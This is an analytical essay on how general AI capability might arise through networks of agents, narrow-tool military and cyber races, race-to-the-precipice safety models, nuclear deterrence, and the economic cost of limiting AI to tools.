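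Tomašev and colleagues argue that the best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose something cheaper that is good enough. For example, if a general model costs $1 per job and fails 2% of the time, and a specialist costs 10 cents and fails 10% of the time, the specialist is the better choice whenever a failure costs less than $11.25. It would make sense for sorting customer emails but not for checking contracts. If the general model's price fell to 20 cents, the specialist would be worth using only where a failure cost less than $1.25. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialists might remain slightly cheaper even then. But the saving may not cover the cost of finding, connecting and supervising them.

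General capability could emerge slowly, as developers add skills and connecting agents gets cheaper. It could also emerge suddenly, if someone introduced an orchestrator that was much better at dividing work among existing agents. A central orchestrator may not be necessary, because agents could find each other through directories and buy the skills they lacked.

It would be hard to know when a network of specialised systems had become generally capable, because there would be no single model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether the network routinely solves tasks that its members can't, and tracking the hardest tasks that the best coalitions can complete and how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities. They would also map which agents communicate, and look for stable, closely connected groups that might be acting as a persistent core. There may be no definite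 moment when the network becomes generally capable, so the trend could be more informative than any threshold. Tomašev and colleagues also want safeguards for the network as well as for each agent.

### What integration costs

Dividing a task among agents creates more places where it can go wrong. If the search agent fetches last year's filing by mistake, the report will be useless even if the next two agents do their jobs perfectly.

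Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and the steps fail independently. If each step is 99% reliable, the chance that the whole task succeeds is 0.99^20, or about 82%. If each step is 95% reliable, the chance is about 36%. If a checker corrects half of those errors, each step becomes 97.5% reliable and the chance of success rises to about 60%.

A single agent that works through 20 steps has this problem too, but a team must also hand work over, and an agent can misunderstand its instructions or leave something important out of its results. The last column of the table adds 19 handovers between the 20 steps, assuming each is as reliable as a step.

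| Reliability of each step | 20 steps | 20 steps and 19 handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 68% |
| 97.5% (95%, with half the errors caught) | 60% | 37% |
| 95% | 36% | 14% |

Real handovers may be much more reliable than this, especially when agents pass structured data instead of prose. The table still shows how much specialisation must improve reliability to be worthwhile. If one general agent did all 20 steps at 98% with no handovers, it would succeed about 67% of the time, almost the same as a team of specialists at 99%.

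It is also optimistic to assume that checkers make errors independently. A second checker that caught half of the errors the first one missed would raise the 60% to about 78%. If it missed all the same errors, the figure would stay at 60%.

### Would one trained system do better?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) agrees that AI services may replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before a single superhuman AGI exists. But he objects that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weaker ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

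One difficulty is that many tasks don't divide neatly. When Ngo wrote his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went along. It isn't clear how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the critique. Ngo accepts that a capable AI might contain separate modules, but he doubts that people could match training at specifying what each module does and how the modules should communicate. People also use the same mental abilities for most of their work, so if many services need similar abilities, putting them in one system should be more efficient.

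To combine services for an unfamiliar task, the orchestrator would need to understand the world broadly and carry out long plans. Ngo thinks it could become the kind of goal-directed agent that the services model was supposed to make unnecessary. In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai similarly asks why someone wouldn't build an AGI by combining existing services as soon as they could.

Shah bases his own objection on the history of machine learning. In computer vision and language processing, networks trained end to end, as a whole from inputs to finished results, outperformed systems that engineers had divided into stages. He therefore expects single agents to overtake services at most tasks later, although he expects services to come first because they need less computing power.

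Drexler replies that general capability involves many different inputs and results, so there is no single "end-to-end" task to train it on. He thinks a component trained in depth on one subject would also be more robust. A car that learned only from driving would rarely see a child chase a ball into the road, but a separate model of how people behave could learn this from playgrounds. Each component of a service can still be trained end to end, so the success of that method on individual tasks isn't evidence against using services.

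He replies that a single agent has to solve the same integration problem internally. If something inside the agent can connect its knowledge of chemistry to its knowledge of finance, a collection of services could use a similar mechanism. He also points to a translation system in which thousands of small "expert" networks came to specialise in different aspects of language, with a manager selecting a few for each fragment of a sentence. The example supports the value of specialisation, but it also supports Ngo's position, because the division of labour came from training the experts and the manager together, without engineers specifying what each expert should do.

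A comparison between a specialised system and a later general model favours Shah's side. OpenAI's 2025 paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes o1-ioi, a system with hand-written strategies for an international programming olympiad. It placed in the 49th percentile at the 2024 contest. o3, a later general model, reached a gold-medal score on that contest under the same limits, without any of those strategies. Because o3 was also newer, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generality. But it does show a risk of investing in specialised systems, which a better general model may make obsolete within months.

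Ngo and Shah were largely right about how to train the underlying models. Drexler's case for building larger systems out of parts is less affected, since a general model can still call a calculator, a database or another model. The remaining question is whether several capable models together can do more than one of them alone.

### Teams against single agents at equal compute

A team of five agents that talk for three rounds makes about fifteen calls to a model. If the team outperforms one agent that makes a single call, the gain could come from working together, from using more compute, or both. Repeated attempts help even without communication, because a program can collect several independent answers and choose the most common one.

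Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled for this by giving single agents and teams the same budget of thinking tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces while reasoning. They tested four models on two sets of questions that require linking several facts. The five team designs included a planner with workers in sequence, workers on parallel subtasks, and a debate. With 500 thinking tokens, single agents answered 39.0% of the questions correctly on average. Debate, the best team design, scored 38.0%, and parallel subtasks scored 34.2%.

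At every budget large enough for useful reasoning, the single agent was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from it. Teams did better at 100 tokens, but that leaves almost no room to reason. There were also exceptions for individual models. With 500 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 60% of one set of questions by itself and 66% in the sequential and debate teams. A single Gemini call tends to produce much less visible reasoning than it is allowed, so a team that makes several calls gets more reasoning out of the same nominal budget. Tran and Kiela suspect that this explains part of the teams' advantage.

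They also give a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that team members write from C. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the document it came from. The argument assumes that the single agent uses everything it reads, which real models don't do with long or confusing material. A team that filters the material first could then do better.

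The inequality also doesn't favour the single agent if the team members start with different information. Suppose three agents each hold a random 0 or 1, and the task is to say whether the total is odd. Any two could only guess, but all three together can answer with certainty. A patchwork should be most useful for tasks like this.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, tested a more realistic version. Five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to choose among four candidates. All five saw the same four criteria, which favoured a wrong candidate. Each copy also saw two of six further criteria that favoured the right one, so the group could find the answer by sharing them. After debating, the group was right 18% of the time, worse than guessing. All five copies mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6% of cases. A single copy that saw all the evidence was right 92.5% of the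 time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. The test shows that a group can hold all the information it needs and still fail to use it, although Llama 3.1 8B is far weaker than current models and a better team might share more.

The same work re-analyses nine published studies of agent teams. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single agent that made one attempt. In 53 of those, the advantage disappeared once the single agent could make several attempts and take a vote. For example, in the study by Choi and colleagues, single attempts were right 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. A vote on the five answers the agents gave before they debated was right 74.7% of the time, so the team's higher score isn't evidence that the debate helped.

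Only 114 of the comparisons held some resource equal, and in those the teams were 1.2 percentage points behind on average. This is weak additional evidence, because 96 of the 114 come from Tran and Kiela's study. If we exclude their sequential design, on the grounds that it is really one agent working in stages, teams are 0.2 points ahead in that study. The other 18 come from Kim and colleagues' coding tasks, where teams were 4.2 points behind with the same limit on iterations. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the collection doesn't represent the whole field.

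At equal compute, then, teams do about as well as single agents on these tests, or slightly worse. That is a problem for the proposed way of recognising patchwork AGI, because a network that solves tasks its members can't solve alone may simply be using more compute. A fair test has to give the single agent as much compute as the network. Most of the tests are also short, so they don't measure how teams would do on a project lasting months, with more material than one agent can usefully handle at once. A company may also prefer a team that is no more accurate than a single agent if the team finishes sooner.

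Sajjadi Mohammadabadi identifies three conditions in which communication can help: agents hold different information, an outside check can separate good answers from bad ones, or the agents are different models that make different mistakes. None of these conditions guarantees a gain. Mixing Llama with another small model, Qwen 2.5, made their errors less alike but hardly improved the accuracy of their vote. Agents that worked on split programming problems and could test their code scored 8.7 points higher than agents that exchanged irrelevant messages, but the uncertainty range included zero.

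Assembled systems have had a more impressive result in medicine. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced MAI-DxO, a Microsoft orchestrator that has one language model play a panel of doctors with different roles. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a newer study, published in *Science*, in which MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. In the 2025 study, which barred physicians from using such materials, the figures were 85.5% and about 20%. On more typical emergency cases in the newer study, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. So an orchestrated system can do very well at a long professional task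 in which each decision affects the next. But the comparison with physicians doesn't separate the panel's contribution from the model's. That would require testing the same model alone, with the same number of calls.

### Do copies of one model count?

Many agent teams, including MAI-DxO's original panel, consist of copies of one general model with different instructions. Whether such a team belongs on the component pathway depends on whether a single copy could do the whole task alone, given the same tools and total compute as the team.

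Access to tools makes this less clear. In the financial report example, perhaps only one copy can run code and only another can search the web. Neither can write the report alone, but the owner could quickly change that by giving one copy both tools. Such a team is a component system only while its permissions stay the same. Further training can create a more lasting difference if it makes each copy much better at one job and worse at the rest. Agents owned by different companies that won't share their private data are also components in a meaningful sense, even if they run on the same model.

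Limited memory is a harder case. Tomašev and colleagues list it among the bottlenecks that a group can get around, because each agent can read a different part of a large body of material. But a single agent could often cover the same material by reading the parts in turn and keeping notes, so the group's main advantage would be speed, which could still be decisive for a task with a deadline.

By this standard, many of today's agent teams are closer to a general system than to a collection of specialists. This alone doesn't put them on the single-system pathway, because several companies may have evenly matched models.

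Copies of the same model are also poor at checking each other's work. In one of the *PACE* experiments, five copies of Llama that debated 250 exam questions were unanimously wrong on 16.4% of them, compared with 2.4% for five copies that answered separately. This matters because the safety benefits that Drexler expects from competing services depend on those services being independent. Tomašev and colleagues do see an advantage in a shared base model, because it makes agents less likely to work at cross purposes.

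## What happens when rivals race to build narrow tools?

On the narrow-tool pathway, nobody develops general capability, either in one system or in a network. A government may lead in finding software flaws but lag badly in drones. In *Beyond MAD?*, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) distinguished this kind of arms race, which they expected to centre on autonomous weapons, from a race to build the first AGI.

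Winning a race to build a narrow tool brings a more limited advantage than winning a race to AGI. The owner of an AGI far ahead of all others could use it on almost any problem, so winning that race might mean winning the rest, whereas the world's best submarine detector only helps its owner find submarines. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) makes a similar point about the United States and China, which compete over advanced models, computing infrastructure, technical standards, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one of these areas doesn't automatically carry over to the others. American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10%, but China could still lead in putting AI into machines.

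Leads in weapons also tend to be short. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda dates the American nuclear monopoly to 1945–1949, and nuclear weapons are much harder to copy than software. According to Lawfare, AI capabilities will probably spread faster than earlier weapons did, and the competition between the United States and China has no finish line. Even a four-year lead can do serious harm to those without it.

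### Cyber operations

An AI tool for cyber operations searches software for flaws, writes code to exploit them and moves through the victim's network. The tools that attract most attention, however, are general language models, so whoever leads in general models is likely to have good hacking tools as well. This makes cyber an imperfect example of a narrow-tool race, but it still shows how competition works within one domain.

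The main advantage is that fewer skilled people can attack more targets. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and exploit development by a group of Chinese undergraduates. The race has far more than two competitors if undergraduates can enter it.

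Whitehouse (2026), chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in *CTO at NCSC Summary* in November that AI-driven intrusions were fast and ran at scale, but that the flaws they found were unsophisticated and well understood. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published in December, has a more alarmed tone.

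*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises an argument by Dave Chismon, another NCSC official, for why AI might favour attackers. An attacker's program can detect when it has succeeded, because the exploit works or the malware sends a signal back to the attacker. AI systems do well at tasks with such a clear result. Defenders have no equivalent signal and have to work on live systems, where a bad patch can shut down a company's network as effectively as an attack. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

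However, defenders can also use AI to find flaws and fix them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a tool can find 90 of them. If the maker runs the tool first and every user installs the fixes, an attacker with the same tool finds nothing. If users take a month to install the fixes, the attacker has a month to exploit those 90 flaws. Whether attackers or defenders gain the advantage depends less on the tool than on who runs it first and how quickly people patch. Montenegro (2026), in *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, notes that, according to Anthropic's own update on its Glasswing project, the bottleneck is verifying, disclosing and patching flaws.

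So far the evidence fits neither extreme. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned in June 2026 that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin reports that by late September software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Britain is building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents meant to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. But Chismon says making such agents safe to act alone is an unsolved problem.

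### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each one. They can keep working when the enemy jams their radio links, react faster than human operators and be used in numbers too large for people to steer individually. *The Great AI Game* (oiip) lists autonomous targeting among the capabilities that armed forces already use.

According to Chatham House, defence and dual-use AI grew faster in 2025, and the EU, Israel, South Korea, the UK and Ukraine are developing their own industries. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an "AI-First" strategy, which the Federation of American Scientists criticises for treating military adoption as a race. It is hard to say who is ahead, because spending and deployment don't show how much autonomy helps in combat.

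Rivals can respond with copies, decoys, jamming and cheap interceptors. If a drone recognises a particular vehicle by its shape, the enemy can change the shape, and the drone's maker has to retrain the software. A more dangerous response is to remove people from decisions to keep up. One risk Dafoe lists in his essay for the Future of Humanity Institute is "flash" escalation, in which autonomous systems on both sides turn an incident into a battle before anyone can intervene.

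### Military sensing

Sensing tools search satellite images, radar and sound recordings for things an enemy is trying to hide. Austin Long, in another essay for the Federation of American Scientists, says machine learning already does much of the first sorting of American satellite images, because there are too many for human analysts.

The most valuable targets are nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how a state might look for them. Under some conditions, radar satellites can detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites that measure depth with pulses of light could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Neither method can follow a submarine continuously, which would take underwater drones that can operate alone for long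 periods. The radar satellites could also find mobile launchers.

A rival can respond by moving its forces more often, building decoys or, as the forum post *AI and ISR* suggests, fooling the software that reads the images. But it is hard to know whether any of this is necessary, because other countries can observe a missile test but can't see that someone has a better algorithm for finding submarines. A navy may not learn that its submarines are exposed until somebody attacks them.

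### Racing to the precipice

In all three domains, a competitor can gain time by testing less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of this temptation. They were writing about a race to build the first powerful AI, but said the model also applies to other technology races in which the winner gains a large advantage.

Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If it succeeds, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. In a disaster, everyone gets 0. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

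Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the leader's margin. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, which makes its expected payoff slightly less than s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader can raise its safety level to Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, without provoking the follower. If Δ = 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If e = 0.5, its safety level is 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. In the second case, the follower's expected payoff from staying behind is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. To overtake, it would need a safety level just under 0.3, so it would gain nothing.

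Halving the enmity lowers the risk by 30 percentage points here, even though neither team gets better at safety. Doubling the leader's margin to 0.6 at full enmity would lower it by the same amount. The leader has room to take precautions when the follower is far behind or doesn't much mind losing.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A large µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. The table applies their formulas with µ = 1.

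| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These percentages illustrate the model and are not estimates for any real race. The table only partly supports the claim in the paper's abstract that danger rises as teams learn more about each other. The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. Once teams know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' can reduce the risk, because a team that sees it is far ahead can afford to be careful. When enmity is high and skill matters more, learning their rivals' capabilities increases the risk instead. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is 33% if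 they know only their own capabilities and 42% if they know both.

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

### What changes without a single prize

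The model assumes there is one prize, which isn't true of narrow tools. The second-best cyber tool is still useful, so losing matters less, which has much the same effect as lowering e. Each contest should therefore be safer than a race for everything, but there are many contests and new ones keep starting. If each round had an independent 5% risk of disaster, the total risk over ten rounds would be about 40%, the same as for the single race in the example above.

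The model also includes only the winner's precautions. In a tool race, both sides use what they build, so a careless loser can cause an accident too. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) extend the model to allow for this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, and find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence on safety grows relative to the winner's.

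Their main change is to add luck. In the original model the team with the higher score always wins. In theirs, a state's chance of winning is

P(1 wins) = exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

where k is capability minus safety and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a performance lead of 0.3, a state wins 57% of the time if m = 1 and 95% of the time if m = 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then buys a larger gain in the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, except when decisiveness is high. They expect high decisiveness when a new technology is a version of an existing one, which describes many drones and cyber tools. Openness about those could therefore backfire.

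How cautious competitors are also depends on whom a disaster would hurt. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the original model assumes a disaster affects all competitors equally. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar assumption about a winner-takes-all race to AGI. If a catastrophe would be just as bad for a state whoever caused it, its size doesn't affect the decision to deploy first, and even an enormous one doesn't deter anybody. Some accidents with narrow tools, such as a drone attacking its own side or a defensive program shutting down its owner's network, mostly hurt the side that cut corners. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race of this kind, with many steps towards supremacy in one domain and a risk that falls only on unsafe players. Those players have a self-interested reason for caution that is missing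 from the AGI case.

Some later models replace the single prize with a stream of rewards. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share a market benefit in each round in proportion to their speed. If ignoring safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast as its only rival, it gets 60% of the benefit and the rival gets 40%. Other models let competitors learn during the race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile waits until it catches up to use a risky technology, but a capable and very hostile one uses it while still behind. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader, contrary to the simple rule that a bigger lead allows more safety.

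*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. The firms can race forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace, which is a serious problem for sensing and cyber tools. *The IAEA Solution* proposes that the leader share some discoveries in return for the laggard giving up one kind of technology. Such a trade may be easier when the tools are in separate domains, because the leader can offer something other than the weapon in question.

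None of this shows how people behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. But each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

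The experiment didn't support either of its planned hypotheses. Unsafe choices were about as common with a 60% maximum risk as with 90%, and participants' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The clearest pattern among the 338 participants came from an exploratory analysis, in which the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high after an opponent had just done so. The evidence is weaker for the finding in the title, that being behind predicts Unsafe play. This effect appeared after both players had chosen Safe, but it was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just played Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was slightly reversed. Short games between individuals are only a rough guide to how governments behave, but the exploratory result suggests that when one side visibly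 cuts corners, the other becomes more likely to do the same.

### How modest tools could weaken nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to survive a nuclear attack and retaliate with a devastating one. A tool that finds hidden weapons threatens that ability even if it can do nothing else.

Disarming a nuclear power is extremely difficult. According to Pimpale, the attacker has to prevent the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept any missiles that survive. It also has to overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Suppose the victim has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of tracking and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is only about 60%. Raising the chance for each submarine to 99% raises the overall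 chance to about 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance that at least one submarine survives to retaliate.

Pimpale thinks a large lead in AI could change this by making military hardware much cheaper. His argument uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the advantage would shift heavily to defence, and a country that struck first could rely on its interceptors to stop the few missiles its rival had left.

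That example requires a hundredfold fall in cost, whereas Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s, which would only make the two weapons equally expensive. The accounts of two rocket companies, which Pimpale uses as evidence, suggest that even a tenfold fall would be hard to achieve. Research and development makes up 28–48% of their spending, and administration and sales 21–22%. If AI eliminated both, production costs of 31–51% would remain, and the interceptor would cost roughly $3 million to $5 million. AI could reduce production costs too, since they include engineers' work and expensive components, but they would have to fall by about two-thirds to four-fifths for a tenfold fall overall.

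A lead this broad would also require AI that can do most engineering work, which is close to the single-system pathway. Narrower tools may matter more because of the fear they cause. A government that suspects a rival can detect its submarines might build more warheads, send out its mobile launchers earlier in a crisis or plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack. Under that last plan, a false alarm could start a war. The Federation of American Scientists describes the same pressure to use weapons before an enemy can destroy them. Because sensing tools leave so little visible trace, a government could feel this pressure even if its rival's tool didn't work. One participant at the federation's February 2026 roundtable stressed that slow human communication can help to calm a crisis.

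A frightened state might also automate its retaliation. Long gives the Soviet Perimetr system as a precedent. Once activated, it would have enabled a nuclear launch without further action by the leadership if certain conditions were met. Long thinks a leader who fears being killed in a first strike, but doesn't trust anybody else with the decision, could be tempted to automate retaliation with AI.

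### How the same tools could strengthen deterrence

NTI (2025) lists more reliable warning and more resilient deterrence among the opportunities that AI and other new technologies offer. According to Long, American warning systems already process infrared and radar data with a high degree of automation, and AI could improve warning by comparing these data with past launches and with intelligence about an enemy's readiness. Long considers the risk of an AI false alarm modest compared with the risk from the existing system. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) expresses more concern about both false alarms and missed attacks.

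The risk of a false alarm depends heavily on how designers combine the sensors. If two independent sensors each gave a false alarm once in 1,000 days, both would do so on the same day only once in a million days. Using a single model to interpret both sets of data could remove this protection, because one mistake in the model would affect the whole assessment.

AI could also make retaliation more certain. Long suggests using it to reroute messages when an attack damages the communications network. A leader confident that orders will still get through has less reason to launch at the first warning. Navies could use detection tools to learn what makes their own submarines visible and to spot drones following them.

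Nuclear defenders can lose most of their weapons and still deter an attack, an advantage that most computer networks lack. If both sides have similar AI, both can build more cheaply, and the cost-exchange ratio between attack and defence stays roughly the same. Short leads in separate domains therefore threaten deterrence less than one large lead in everything, provided governments can tell which they face.

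## Could development stop at tools, and what would that cost?

In a narrow-tool race, developers don't build a general agent, but they haven't ruled it out. Some researchers want to make this a deliberate choice by developing powerful tools and holding back from AI that can do almost anything without supervision. Their proposal allows more than the narrow-tool pathway does, since their tools can be general. The benefits we would give up depend on what tools can do without agents, and the policy would fail if tools turned into agents anyway.

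### Which systems the policy would stop

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre opposes building AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would let companies build systems that lack at least one of these properties, such as self-driving cars, AlphaGo and small language models, with stricter rules for systems that combine more of them. Several of these rules require a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough.

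| Strong properties | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limits on harm, and a permanent off-switch |
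| Any model above the compute caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The caps in the last row are 10^27 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running it. Aguirre wants the chips to help enforce these caps. A chip could prove its location, connect only to chips on an approved list, and stop working once it had used up its licensed number of operations. Only a handful of companies make the relevant hardware, so governments would have few to supervise. The United States would begin by pausing larger training runs, and an international agency would later take over the limits.

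The running cap would affect some systems far more than others. On Aguirre's rough figures, the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10^15 FLOP per second to write as fast as a person thinks, so the cap would let it run about 30,000 times faster. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, needed something like 10^20 FLOP per second to solve a set of visual puzzles at human speed, so under the cap it could solve them no faster than a person.

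A fixed cap also weakens over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that applied to general models, the training cap would have to fall from 10^27 to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP within three years to exclude the same systems. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, the largest models had used up to about 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the cap. If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, it would have reached the cap around September 2026, so the cap would probably restrict leading companies today.

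Aguirre would change liability law first, because regulation takes years. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm those systems caused, even if nobody could prove negligence, and executives could be personally liable in the worst cases. Developers could avoid this strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

Passivity is the hardest of these to show. Aguirre requires that a passive system have very little ability to act, even after modest modification. He concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be poor at long-range planning, or to avoid questions about what to do. A chatbot would probably not qualify if someone could turn it into an agent by giving it a browser and telling it to keep going.

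### A stage or a destination?

Foresight Institute explored a future built on tools in *AI Pathways* (2025), a pair of scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. In the Tool AI pathway, which runs to 2035, powerful AI with limited agency delivers many of the benefits people expect from AGI. The other scenario is about decentralised and defensive technology. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents both as starting points for criticism, not as predictions or endorsements.

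Petrini and Erkers interviewed experts including Aguirre, the economist Anton Korinek and researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nearly all the interviewees preferred a tool-based future, at least in the near term. This surprised one reader, because only one of 39 people in the reader's own survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had voted to ban AI agents. A member of the project team replied that the interviewees saw Tool AI as a great solution, "but mostly interim", and might have answered very differently if asked about forever. The team member thought they wanted time to adapt to tools and prepare for AGI before deciding whether to build it.

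Aguirre also leaves open the possibility of building controllable AGI later, after a global discussion. Both proposals are therefore closer to a long pause than a permanent ban, and the relevant loss is what the world would miss out on during the pause.

### RAND's two worlds

The fullest estimate of the cost of stopping at tools comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two extreme cases between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI helps human workers and researchers but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems do any job at least as well as people and can copy themselves. Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and do what people want, that displaced workers move smoothly into other activities, and that there is no political backlash or war.

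The economy's output, Y, depends on physical capital K, technology A and the number of human workers H. Agent World adds N agents, each of which does the work of ω people:

Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1−α)

Sytsma sets α, which measures how strongly output responds to capital, at 0.35 and lets ω range from 1 to 10. If there are as many agents as workers and each agent does the work of three people, the effective workforce is four times as large. Output then rises by a factor of 4^0.65, or about 2.5, even without new factories or inventions.

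The second difference is in research. Tools make each human researcher 10–90% more productive, so they can never double the research effort. Agents count as extra researchers, each worth one to twenty people, and their number grows with the stock of AI hardware. The model assumes that society spends 0.3–10% of GDP on that hardware and that the hardware's price falls by 15% a year. It represents self-replication by also letting each unit of hardware support more agents as computing gets cheaper, starting at some date between 2026 and 2030. In both worlds, new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

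Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

| World | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045, relative to a world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy ends up about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, but a few runs with explosive growth pull that average up. Growth of 4.6% a year for twenty years, compared with 2.0%, would make it only about 1.7 times as large, which is a better guide to the typical run and still a very large difference.

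### Where the growth gap comes from

Agent World's advantage follows almost directly from its definition, because people there can buy more workers, while human population limits the workforce in a world with only tools. Sytsma acknowledges this and presents the model as a way to estimate the size of the gap.

The size of the growth gap depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing can support. Sytsma varies this number a thousandfold and describes it as highly speculative, with no direct evidence. The next most important factors are the share of GDP spent on AI hardware, for which there is limited evidence, and the research productivity of an agent, for which there is none. The gap is also very sensitive to whether agents make new ideas harder or easier to find. Changing the parameter for this by 0.01 moves the gap by nearly one percentage point in the middle of its range,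 and by up to three at the extremes.

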